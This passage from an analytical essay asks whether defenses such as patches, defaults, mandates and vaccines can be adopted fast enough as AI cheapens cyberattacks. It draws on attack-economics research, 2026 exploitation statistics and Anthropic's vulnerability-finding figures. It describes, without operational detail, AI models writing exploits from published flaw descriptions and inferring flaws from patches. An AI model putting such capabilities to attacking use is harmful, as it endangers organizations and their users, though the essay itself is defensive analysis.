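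A much more intensive program in Bangladesh did far better. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports a trial in 600 villages with more than 340,000 adults. In half the villages, staff gave every household free masks, explained why masks mattered, asked local leaders to wear them, and stopped people without masks in markets and at mosques to remind them to wear one. Proper mask use was 42% in these villages, compared with 13% in the others. Adding text messages or rewards for the village did not increase mask use further.

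The effect on infections was smaller. The share of people with Covid symptoms and antibodies was about 9% lower in the mask villages, and about 11% lower in those that got surgical masks instead of cloth ones. The uncertainty ranges extend to roughly no effect. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalyzed the data and pointed out that the two groups had nearly the same number of confirmed cases, 1,086 and 1,106. Most of the estimated benefit depends on staff having enrolled more people in the mask villages, and the staff knew which villages had been given masks.

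Mask use also declined, and five months after the program began it was only about 10 percentage points higher than in the comparison villages. To sustain it, the staff in Bangladesh would have had to keep going back to the markets, whereas a default persists without further work.

### Comparing the effects

Percentage points make these cases hard to compare, because a measure that starts at 90% cannot add 30 points. A fairer measure is the share of the gap to full coverage that it closed. If coverage rises from c₀ to c₁, this is

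(c₁ − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

| Measure | Kind | Coverage without it | Coverage with it | Period | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption in Chrome | Built in and default | 30–45% | 95–99% | About 5 years | Over 90% |
| US seat-belt laws | Required | 14% | 91% | 41 years | 90% |
| New York's seat-belt law alone | Required | 16% | 46% | 9 months | 36% |
| French mandate, meningitis C vaccine | Required | 39% | 76% | 1 year | 61% |
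| Italian mandate, measles vaccine | Required | 87.3% | 94.5% | 3 years | 57% |
| California school vaccine rules | Required | 90.2% | 95.1% | 4 years | 50% |
| French Covid certificates | Required for some activities | 65% | 78% | 6 months | 37% |
| CISA's one-week deadline | Required | 34% | 54% | 1 week | 29% |
| Free masks and in-person reminders in Bangladesh | Encouraged | 13% | 42% | 8 weeks | 33% |
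| Text messages about flu shots | Encouraged | 29.4% | 31.4% | 3 months | 3% |

The rows for masks, text messages, the CISA deadline and the Covid certificates compare a group that had the measure with a real or estimated group that did not. The other rows compare the same population before and after the measure, so their figures also include the effect of anything else that changed.

By this measure, the mandates in Italy and California had larger effects than their small percentage-point gains suggest. They roughly halved the unprotected group, which can determine whether measles outbreaks die out. The table also shows that "encouragement" covers very different measures. A text message leaves the recipient to do all the work, while the Bangladesh program delivered free masks to people's homes. The bed nets in Kenya were also free.

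Defaults have produced the strongest results, probably because they protect people who do nothing. People who are busy, forgetful or indifferent don't turn on an optional tool, but they keep one that the supplier has already turned on. Only people with a definite objection bother to switch it off. Mandates mostly work on people who are willing but slow. They have less effect on firm refusers, who in many communities are the group that matters for an outbreak.

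### Backlash

Some people resist protection because it is forced on them. From the 1974 model year, a US safety rule led carmakers to fit most new cars with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The interlock was close to a perfect default, but drivers hated it. Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974, and no state had a law requiring seat belt use for another ten years. Voters in four of the first states to pass such laws (Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon) repealed them by referendum. All four states later brought them back, and by 2025 New Hampshire was the only state without a belt law for adults.

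As far as anyone has measured, opposition to seat belts did not make people less willing to use other safety equipment, but vaccines may be different. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016) asked participants in an experiment to make decisions about two fictitious vaccines. When the first was compulsory, people with negative views of vaccination became angrier, and their uptake of the second, voluntary one was 39% lower. Real parents might behave differently, but the result suggests that a mandate for one vaccine could reduce coverage of another.

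US experience with Covid provides some support for this. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) compared states that required certain workers to get the Covid vaccine with states that banned such requirements. They found no sign that the mandates had raised Covid vaccination, and people in the mandate states were less likely to get boosters or flu shots than the comparison suggested. This is compatible with the French finding, because certificates in France affected almost every adult who wanted to eat out, while most state mandates covered only public employees or health workers. Many people in France were also undecided, whereas US opinion had largely split along party lines.

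Backlash can threaten requirements that have worked for decades. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all vaccine mandates in the state, including those for schools. School vaccine exemptions have risen across the country since the pandemic. This may be a reaction against the Covid rules, but that is hard to separate from other causes, such as false claims about vaccine safety.

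Defaults seem to cause less anger when people can easily turn them off. Chrome users can disable the new warning, whereas the interlock punished the driver every time. Few people objected when WhatsApp began encrypting their messages, since it took nothing away from them, although several governments did because the police could no longer read messages in transit. An easy opt-out reduces coverage a little, which is acceptable for a total-effort defense but may not be for a weakest-link one.

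### When no supplier controls the switch

A protection can become the default only if someone is able to make it the default. WhatsApp's owner controlled the app at both ends of every conversation, and a few browser makers could pressure millions of websites. DNSSEC, which protects the Internet's address system, has had no supplier with comparable control or influence.

When someone types the name of a bank's website, the computer asks the domain name system for the site's numerical address. An attacker who forges the answer can send the customer to a fake site. DNSSEC adds a digital signature to each answer, but it protects the customer only if the name's owner signs and the company that looks up the address, usually an Internet provider, checks the signature. Engineers settled the current standard in 2005, and the operators of the system's top level began signing it in July 2010. In the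 mid-2020s, about a third of the world's users had providers that checked signatures, but only about one in twenty .com names were signed. If signing and checking were unrelated and people visited all .com names equally often, fewer than 2% of .com lookups would have been fully protected.

Incentives explain much of DNSSEC's low adoption. Signing a domain name gives its owner no visible benefit, because browsers do not warn visitors about unsigned names and HTTPS already prevents many of the same attacks. A mistake in signing makes the site unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures. DNSSEC has spread much further where one organization changed the incentives. The organization that runs the Dutch .nl domain gave the companies that sell .nl names a discount for each name they signed, and those companies then signed their customers' names in bulk. Well over half of .nl names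 are now signed.

Adoption of IPv6, the newer system of Internet addresses, has been similarly slow, although IPv6 is not mainly a protective measure. Engineers published the standard in 1998 because the old addresses were going to run out. More than 25 years later, about half of Google's users connect with it. Each network had to upgrade its own equipment, and workarounds kept the old system working.

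Many physical defenses resemble DNSSEC more than WhatsApp. Air filters, for example, have to be installed in each building, so no company can turn them on for everyone. A government could require filters in new buildings, as it required seat belts in new cars, but buildings last much longer than cars, so the filters would take longer to spread. The success of software defaults is therefore weak evidence that defenses like these would be widely adopted. Seat belts and vaccines are better precedents, and their gains depended on laws that people were willing to accept.

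### How long high coverage takes

Some people told Buterin that human-level AI might be three years away, and few of these cases moved that fast. Web encryption took about five years to reach 95% in Chrome, even though the product was free and the largest browser makers supported it. Seat belts took decades. The faster cases were WhatsApp, which took about 17 months, and Google, which enrolled 150 million people in a few months.

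The fast cases had a default or a rule, and they also had an existing means of delivery. WhatsApp's users had installed the app, and Google's customers had accounts with a phone number on file. When France announced its Covid certificates, it already had the vaccine, the clinics and a way to issue the proof. A new type of air treatment or a home test for an unknown virus would have no such means of delivery at first.

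Making the rule also takes time. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, but its main requirements will not apply until December 2027, and then chiefly to products that manufacturers place on the market after that date. If owners then replace a fifth of their remaining older devices each year, half of the devices in use will meet the rules by early 2031, more than eight years after the proposal.

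Preparation can shorten this delay. While the danger is still remote, a government could draft an emergency rule, decide what would trigger it, and pay suppliers to build in the equipment. It could not count on the public to accept the rule, but the French figures suggest that some people respond to a credible deadline before it arrives. Mills and Rüttenauer found that vaccinations began to rise about 20 days before certificates became compulsory.

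## Why low adoption has been survivable so far

Most people and organizations have neglected computer security for decades, and in any given year most of them have come to no serious harm. If that continues, low adoption matters less than the objection implies.

### Where the attacks go

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, gives examples of security neglect. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Fewer than 40% of system administrators had installed a long-available patch against the Slapper worm. Yet criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. The rate may be higher today, but most people in the 2026 FIDO Alliance survey still knew of no compromised account.

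Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that there are far too few attackers for every Internet user to face one of their own. He assumes two billion users, so even two million criminals would have 1,000 users each. Security specialists often picture one user facing one attacker who tries every method until something works. If everyone faced such an attacker, nearly all careless users would be victims.

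Criminals who want money therefore tend to attack in bulk, and a bulk attack has to pay on average. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, and a success brings in G, the attack is worthwhile only if

p × G > C

An attacker also has to find targets and turn access into money, which can be harder than breaking in. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, for example, so a thief needs accomplices to send the money on in a form that the bank cannot recall.

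Florêncio and Herley illustrate the condition with people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1% of users do this, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account per million users tried. A trick this simple would attract others, and if 100 attackers try it, they all reach the same accounts and share the proceeds. If each account holds $100, each attacker gains an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per user attacked.

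The people with bad passwords are safe in this example because there are too few of them to make the search worthwhile. Florêncio and Herley conclude that a crowd's defense against bulk attacks depends on the total effort of its users, even though each user alone would be only as safe as their weakest point. Careless users can therefore free ride on careful ones, and all users can even be careless and stay safe, provided they are careless in different ways.

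There is some evidence that the effort of developing attacks holds attackers back. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reasoned that if writing an attack program takes a lot of upfront work, mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a product, prefer easy flaws, and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures fitted these predictions.

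### An example with 100,000 firms

The same reasoning applies to organizations that don't patch. Suppose 100,000 firms use a program with a known flaw, 2% of them have not patched it, and criminals cannot tell which ones without trying to break in. Each attempt costs $500, mostly for a skilled person's time. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table.

| Size of firm | Number of firms | Gain from a successful attack | Average gain per attempt |
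|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Medium | 9,000 | $20,000 | $400 |
| Small | 90,000 | $5,000 | $100 |

Only the large firms are worth attacking, and 20 of them become victims. The other 1,980 unpatched firms escape, but their safety depends on what other firms do and on the cost of an attack. If more than 2.5% of medium-sized firms left the flaw open, the average gain would exceed $500 and criminals would start attacking firms of that size. Managers who have skipped patching for years without harm might still reasonably decide that it is a waste of money.

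### Murphy and Stone's argument

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will end this kind of safety for trailing-edge organizations. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many organizations are easy to break into, but criminals attack only a small share of them.
2. One reason is a shortage of skilled attackers. Until recently, a person had to choose the target, adapt the attack and find a way through the victim's network, and well-paid software jobs drew away many of the people who could do this.
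3. Another reason is the risk of arrest. Investigators can often identify attackers from reused code, working hours and other habits.
4. AI weakens both restraints. It can do much of the skilled work, coach people who lack the skills, and leave fewer personal traces.
5. Organizations that neglect security will therefore face many more attacks, and most will need months or years to improve.

For the second step, Murphy and Stone observe that there are far more vulnerable companies than attacks and infer that the supply of attackers must be what limits the number of attacks. Herley's work suggests another limit, the difficulty of making money from a break-in, which AI might do less to remove.

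Murphy and Stone have more direct evidence that AI can replace skill. While helping to build a test of AI hacking ability, one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws within hours. He gave it only the flaws' published descriptions and access to the code's change history. The claim that AI will hide attackers is more speculative, and they expect investigators to develop new methods in time.

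They also argue that AI will speed up attacks on known flaws. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and they may find similar flaws nearby. In 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that had no patch yet. So an organization that matched today's best patching times might still be too slow.

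Murphy and Stone consider three replies. One is that attackers already hold back, because too much damage would force governments to respond. They doubt this would last, since a larger number of attackers would all have to hold back, and attackers can't predict how much damage they will do. The group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said afterward that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

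Another reply is that AI helps defenders too. Murphy and Stone agree, but they think firms with old systems and few staff will be slow to benefit.

The remaining reply is that a firm may be right to accept the risk if breaches cost it less than prevention would. Murphy and Stone answer that a firm that waits for an attack before investing may find everyone else trying to hire the same few specialists. Modernizing old systems also takes years. Equifax had spent two years on a modernization plan before its breach and had still missed several of the main goals. Much of the damage from breaches also falls on customers and the public. The shortage of specialists and the slowness of modernization are strong reasons to invest early if attacks increase suddenly, but if they increase gradually, a firm could watch what happens to its competitors and still act in time. The harm to outsiders gives governments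 a reason to intervene even if the firm's own decision is sensible.

### If attacks become ten times cheaper

If the cost of an attempt in the example falls from $500 to $50, all three sizes of firm are worth attacking. The number of victims rises from 20 to 2,000, although no firm has become more careless. The criminals' total takings rise only about fourfold, from $4 million to $16.6 million, because most of the new victims are small.

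The firms could restore their old safety by patching more. An attack becomes unprofitable when the unpatched share falls below C/G, so if the attack's cost falls tenfold, the unpatched share must also fall tenfold.

| Size of firm | Coverage that makes attacks unprofitable at $500 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 99.75% | 99.975% |
| Medium | 97.5% | 99.75% |
| Small | 90% | 99% |

As the cost of an attack approaches zero, the necessary coverage approaches 100%. Herley makes the same point more generally, arguing that if attacks cost nothing, criminals can attack everyone all the time, and each user is again only as safe as their weakest point. Cheaper attacks therefore strengthen the objection by raising both the harm from a given shortfall and the coverage that a defense needs.

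However, AI may not reduce every cost. Suppose that $400 of the original $500 pays for breaking in and AI cuts this to $40, while the other $100 pays for things AI cannot do, such as recruiting accomplices to move the money. An attack then costs $140, attacks on small firms still lose money, and there are 200 victims instead of 2,000. A limited supply of attackers could also keep the number of victims down. If the available criminals had time for 1,000 attempts before and AI lets them make 10,000, they can reach the large and medium-sized firms but not the small ones. To attack all 100,000 firms, they would need either recruits or systems that work almost unsupervised, so it matters a great deal whether AI also lets unskilled people carry out attacks.

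Lower attack costs also make it easier to find the right targets. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. He must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. For comparison, by the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If attempts cost a tenth as much, the criminal needs only one success in 200, and the trait has to be only 50 times as common.

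AI could also help criminals find unpatched firms. If criminals in the 100,000-firm example could tell from outside which 2,000 firms were unpatched, attacking all of them would be profitable even at $500 each. Automated scans can already detect missing patches in some Internet-facing programs, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to extend this to more programs.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach, such as mass phishing emails, from those that take effort for each victim. Most types of attack took effort for each victim, which protected ordinary users because only rich targets were worth the effort. An email that mentions the victim's colleagues and current projects used to take a person some time to research and write. A language model can do this for thousands of people,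 so this protection is probably weaker now.

### Exploited flaws in 2026

If Murphy and Stone are right, attacks should be increasing, but two reports from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they are. According to headlines in July, attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws found with AI. In September, Google reported a sharp rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit.

The 1% comes from *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026). VulnCheck, a security company, checked 1,061 flaws that two public lists credit to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is close to the figure for flaws in general, as the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number newly published. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) presents the result as a counterweight to warnings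 of a "vulnpocalypse".

The result suggests that flaws found with AI are no more dangerous than others, but it is weak evidence about whether AI helps attackers. The 1.3% leaves out criminals who use AI to exploit flaws that people discovered. It also leaves out criminals who find flaws with AI and keep them secret, because the lists contain only reported flaws. Many of the 1,061 flaws are also recent, and attacks often begin months after publication. VulnCheck says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with discovery.

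Google counted 141 exploited flaws among those disclosed from January to August 2026, compared with 127 for all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in The Record. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the growth as almost 100%, but its monthly averages, 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026, imply a rise of about 70%.

The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the percentage stays constant, because the number of disclosed flaws is growing so fast. By Google's count, disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If attackers keep exploiting about 1% of flaws and the number of flaws doubles, owners have twice as many urgent patches to install.

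The two companies do disagree about how fast the count is rising, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January–June | Flaws of any age with first evidence of exploitation in the period | 495 | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| Google | January–August | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 141 | Up about 70% a month on 2025 |

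Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives two more totals for January to June, 239 flaws in its own catalog and 82 in CISA's. Because the totals differ so much, a change in any one could reflect new sources of information as well as new attacks. WordPress plugins, for example, make up a large part of VulnCheck's list, and WordPress security companies have expanded their reporting since 2024. Google's period also includes July and August, when disclosures were highest.

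Google's breakdown is more useful for the question of adoption. Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, rose only from 8 a month to 11. If the monthly totals include all the zero-days, other exploited flaws nearly tripled, from 2.5 a month to 7. Most of those flaws already had a patch, so installing it promptly could have stopped the attacks. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. It suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch fixed, as Murphy and Stone predicted.

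VulnCheck's data support this only in part. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was about 200, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers also still exploit old flaws. Of the 495 exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted, 148 had been public for more than a year.

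These figures don't measure the number of victims. A flaw that criminals use against three companies adds as much to the total as one they use against 30,000, so the data cannot show whether attackers have begun to reach the small and neglected organizations they used to ignore. Attackers do appear to have better means of reaching them. In May, Google (2026) reported what it believed was the first zero-day attack program developed with AI, which criminals had planned to use on a large scale. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published in November, describes a shift to autonomous attacks, though it also promotes a Google product for stopping them.

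### Attackers who want damage

The profit condition does not protect against attackers who want to cause harm. Florêncio and Herley exclude such attackers from their model, along with well-funded groups that pursue a particular target for months. A hostile government does not need to sell what it steals, and a bank's ability to reverse transfers does not stop someone who wants to shut down a hospital.

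These attackers are limited by their budgets. With $5 million and a cost of $500 per attempt, an attacker can try 10,000 of the firms in the example and will succeed against about 200. At $50 per attempt, the same budget is enough to try all 100,000 firms, and the attacker succeeds against 2,000. No level of patch adoption makes the attacker lose interest. Each extra firm that patches reduces the damage, but unpatched firms cannot rely on other firms' patching to protect them.

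An attack can also be disastrous for others even if it makes the attacker little money. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, but its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

Society's main protections against destructive attackers have been the scarcity of people with both the skill and the wish to do serious damage, and governments' fear of retaliation. AI could weaken the first by supplying the skill, but it would weaken the second only if the attacking government expected to remain unidentified. The history of profit-seeking crime is therefore a poor guide to how many destructive attacks to expect or how bad they would be.

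### A single catastrophe

Many organizations improve their security only after they, or others like them, are attacked. This works tolerably when attacks are spread out over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of organizations are unprotected. Each wave of attacks hits a tenth of the organizations still unprotected, and half of the unprotected organizations hear the news and fix the problem before the next wave. The first wave hits 4% of all organizations, the second hits 2%, and the total never exceeds 8%. A single attack on every unprotected organization at once would hit 40%.

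Real organizations learn more slowly than this. Nine years after WannaCry, the median time to patch a flaw that attackers already exploit is still about three months. But attacking everyone at once is difficult because organizations run different software, and an attack that works on one may fail on the next. Shared components such as Log4j reduce this variety, though, and an attacker with capable AI might get around it by writing a separate attack for each kind of system.

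A long period without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% every year, there would still be a 36% chance of getting through twenty years without one. And those years would only be evidence of the risk before AI made attacks cheaper.

Low vaccination has been survivable partly because the diseases involved are rarely fatal where medical care is good. The measles outbreaks in the Americas killed 82 people, about one in 700 patients. A disease as deadly as smallpox would have killed about 17,000 with the same number of cases. Many more families would then probably have accepted a vaccine out of fear, if one existed. But if a pathogen infected most people before anyone fell ill, as in the scenario Buterin answered, there would be no earlier cases to frighten people into getting vaccinated in time.

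## Whether AI can close the adoption gap itself

AI already makes it much cheaper to find software flaws and write patches for them, but the objection's fourth premise is that AI will still not get defenses adopted in time. The largest public test so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic let about 50 organizations use its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own products. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

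According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depends on how fast they can check, report and patch the flaws that AI finds.

### From discovery to installation

Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library built into billions of devices. The model also wrote a working attack that forged digital certificates, which would let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Normally, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces such a finding, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. The wolfSSL maintainers have released a patch, but the maker of each affected device has to build it into its own software, and the owner then has to install the update.

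A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) counts the open-source flaws at each stage.

| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not counted |

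The fourth row includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic reported without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Thousands of confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

On May 22, the dashboard showed patches for 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November 2, the share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Claude models found about 91 candidate flaws a day, Anthropic reported about 21 to maintainers, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, patching the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

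The 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports are recent and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. The 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 are well past that deadline, at more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39% of the flaws would have a known patch.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90 days had only begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding work for maintainers who were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. The reports now cover 680 projects, with an average of about 7.5 flaws each. At that rate, a project with the average number of flaws would need about 15 weeks to patch them one after another.

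Maintainers seem to patch the worst flaws first. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic estimated to be serious (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). The low overall share of flaws patched therefore somewhat overstates the danger.

### The dispute over the numbers

VulnCheck, the company behind the 1% exploitation figure, counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217, only 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates grew by almost 12,000.

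The 217 comes from a ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. Anthropic first lists each flaw only as a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. The hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not change them. Anthropic names the flaw in the ledger only when its disclosure period ends, typically about 45 days after a patch comes out, whereas the dashboard counts every patch Anthropic knows about. This difference and the ledger's infrequent updates probably explain much of the gap between 217 and 629. VulnCheck has itself found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the main public catalog of flaws, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

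VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. This figure better reflects how much safer users are than how fast maintainers work, because attackers can exploit flaws that nobody has reported. It is a poor measure of maintainers' speed since most of the candidates have never reached them.

VulnCheck also objects that the ledger marks more than 1,650 findings as duplicates, which suggests that someone else often finds a flaw first. Users benefit from a fix no matter who found the flaw. But if other people are finding the same flaws, attackers probably can too, so a long wait between discovery and repair is dangerous.

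The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a faster route that sends participating projects reports no human has checked. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, have published their verdicts on 25 such reports. They judged that 19 were not security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. One project is a small sample, and a finding can be a real bug without being a security flaw. But someone has to read a false report before rejecting it, and this service moves that work from Anthropic to the maintainers. Anthropic's guide to the service, *OSS Scanner*, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service for those that can keep up with the reports they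 get.

In June, the security specialist Bruce Schneier had called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), finding it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but it also sells security tools and benefits if people think its models are unusually good at finding flaws. Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. That dispute matters less for the question of adoption, because even by Anthropic's own figures, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

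The counts of 217 and 629 exclude repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed. The counts also don't track whether owners installed the patches. If owners install these patches about as fast as they install others, half of affected systems will still be exposed roughly three months after a patch comes out.

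### Repairs by the owners of the code

AI has sped up repair much more where one organization owns the code and can change it without asking anyone. Business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in the tool's first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. The comparison is rough, because many companies took part and their flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic also attributes most of the difference to ownership. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, and most copies of Firefox update automatically.

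Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes an AI tool that traces how data moves through a program, explains each flaw it finds, rates its confidence that the flaw is real, and drafts instructions for a patch. A person then works through the fix with the AI's help. Since August, customers have also been able to scan their code with a stronger model, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

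When software makers fix more flaws, their customers have more patches to install. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. In the earlier example, a careful firm patched every 141 days and had about seven known flaws open on average. If flaws come to light five times as often, the formula for its schedule says it should patch every 63 days, but it will then have about 16 open on average. The extra flaws were in the software all along, but each published patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes.

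To get back to an average of seven open flaws, the firm would have to cut the cost of a shutdown from $10,000 to $2,000. AI might do the testing and installation for almost nothing, but if $6,000 of the $10,000 is business lost while the system is down, even free labor would only lower the average to 12.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A more ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving that code has no flaws of a certain kind, so that it needs fewer patches. Someone writes a precise statement of what a program must never do, then a mathematical proof that it never does it. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof. This used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it.

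Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has now done this for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements for Claude to prove. A proof covers every possible input up to a set size, not only the inputs a fuzz test tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 megabytes.

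Claude also found flaws that the tests had missed. A program that could crash could not be verified until someone fixed the flaw. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them.

OpenNET puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. That is too much for people to read. But the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it does no harm if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. This removes the need for people to check the AI's work, which is the step that has slowed Glasswing most.

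People still have to check that the statement being proved is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. For example, the proofs for the 123 libraries cover 239 entry points where the fuzz tests call a library, so they do not cover code that no test reaches. They also apply to versions compiled for RISC-V, a chip type that few desktop computers and servers use. The same library compiled for an ordinary Intel chip is a different sequence of instructions and would need its own proof. A program that never crashes can also still show a patient's records to the wrong person.

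Proofs would help adoption mainly by reducing how often owners have to act. Suppose a library needs six security patches a year and an owner has a 90% chance of installing each one on time. If the six are independent, the owner has only a 53% chance of installing them all on time. If a proven version needed no further patches, the owner would have to act only once, with a 90% chance of success. Galois, which sells formal verification, therefore hopes in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs can end the race to patch. But owners still have to make that one change, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs "with concrete plans for adoption of the verified code".

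### Chatbots and vaccination

With vaccines, AI would have to change what people do, and efforts to persuade people have a poor record. Chatbots might do better than leaflets because they can answer each parent's questions at any hour and at almost no cost. Two randomized trials from 2025 tested chatbots for promoting the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer.

Zhiyuan Hou and colleagues (2025) gave parents of middle-school girls in China access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. By the end, about 7% had gotten their daughters vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with about 2% of parents without the chatbot. The chatbot thus closed about 5% of the gap to full coverage, slightly more than the text messages about flu shots did. This is encouraging for such a cheap intervention, although some parents may not have kept their appointments.

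Neil Sehgal and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot on 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain, comparing it with official health material and with no message. A conversation of about three minutes made parents more willing to vaccinate than no message did, but it worked no better than the official material, and its effect faded sooner. The trial measured parents' stated intentions, which often differ from what they do.

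AI may be most useful here for practical help such as reminders and bookings, which have worked better than arguments. An AI system could call the family of every kindergartner who has neither a complete measles record nor an exemption, find the missing paperwork or book a visit, and call again if the family misses it. Health departments already know how to do this but lack the staff. Families who distrust the health department would probably distrust its AI system too.

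### The second-strongest AI

Buterin's argument that AI will close the gap is about a more distant future. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's ability to build and defend roughly unchanged. He expects that by the time the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second-strongest will be able to equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. Today's slow adoption would be weak evidence about that world, because AIs would install the equipment instead of people and governments.

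Installing filters is a smaller job than covering a continent with factories. But the argument also needs someone other than the attacker to have an AI that is almost as strong, and that AI has to work for the people it is supposed to protect. Buterin accepts the first condition. He writes that defense is unrealistic if one party gets far ahead, so he wants advanced AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power.

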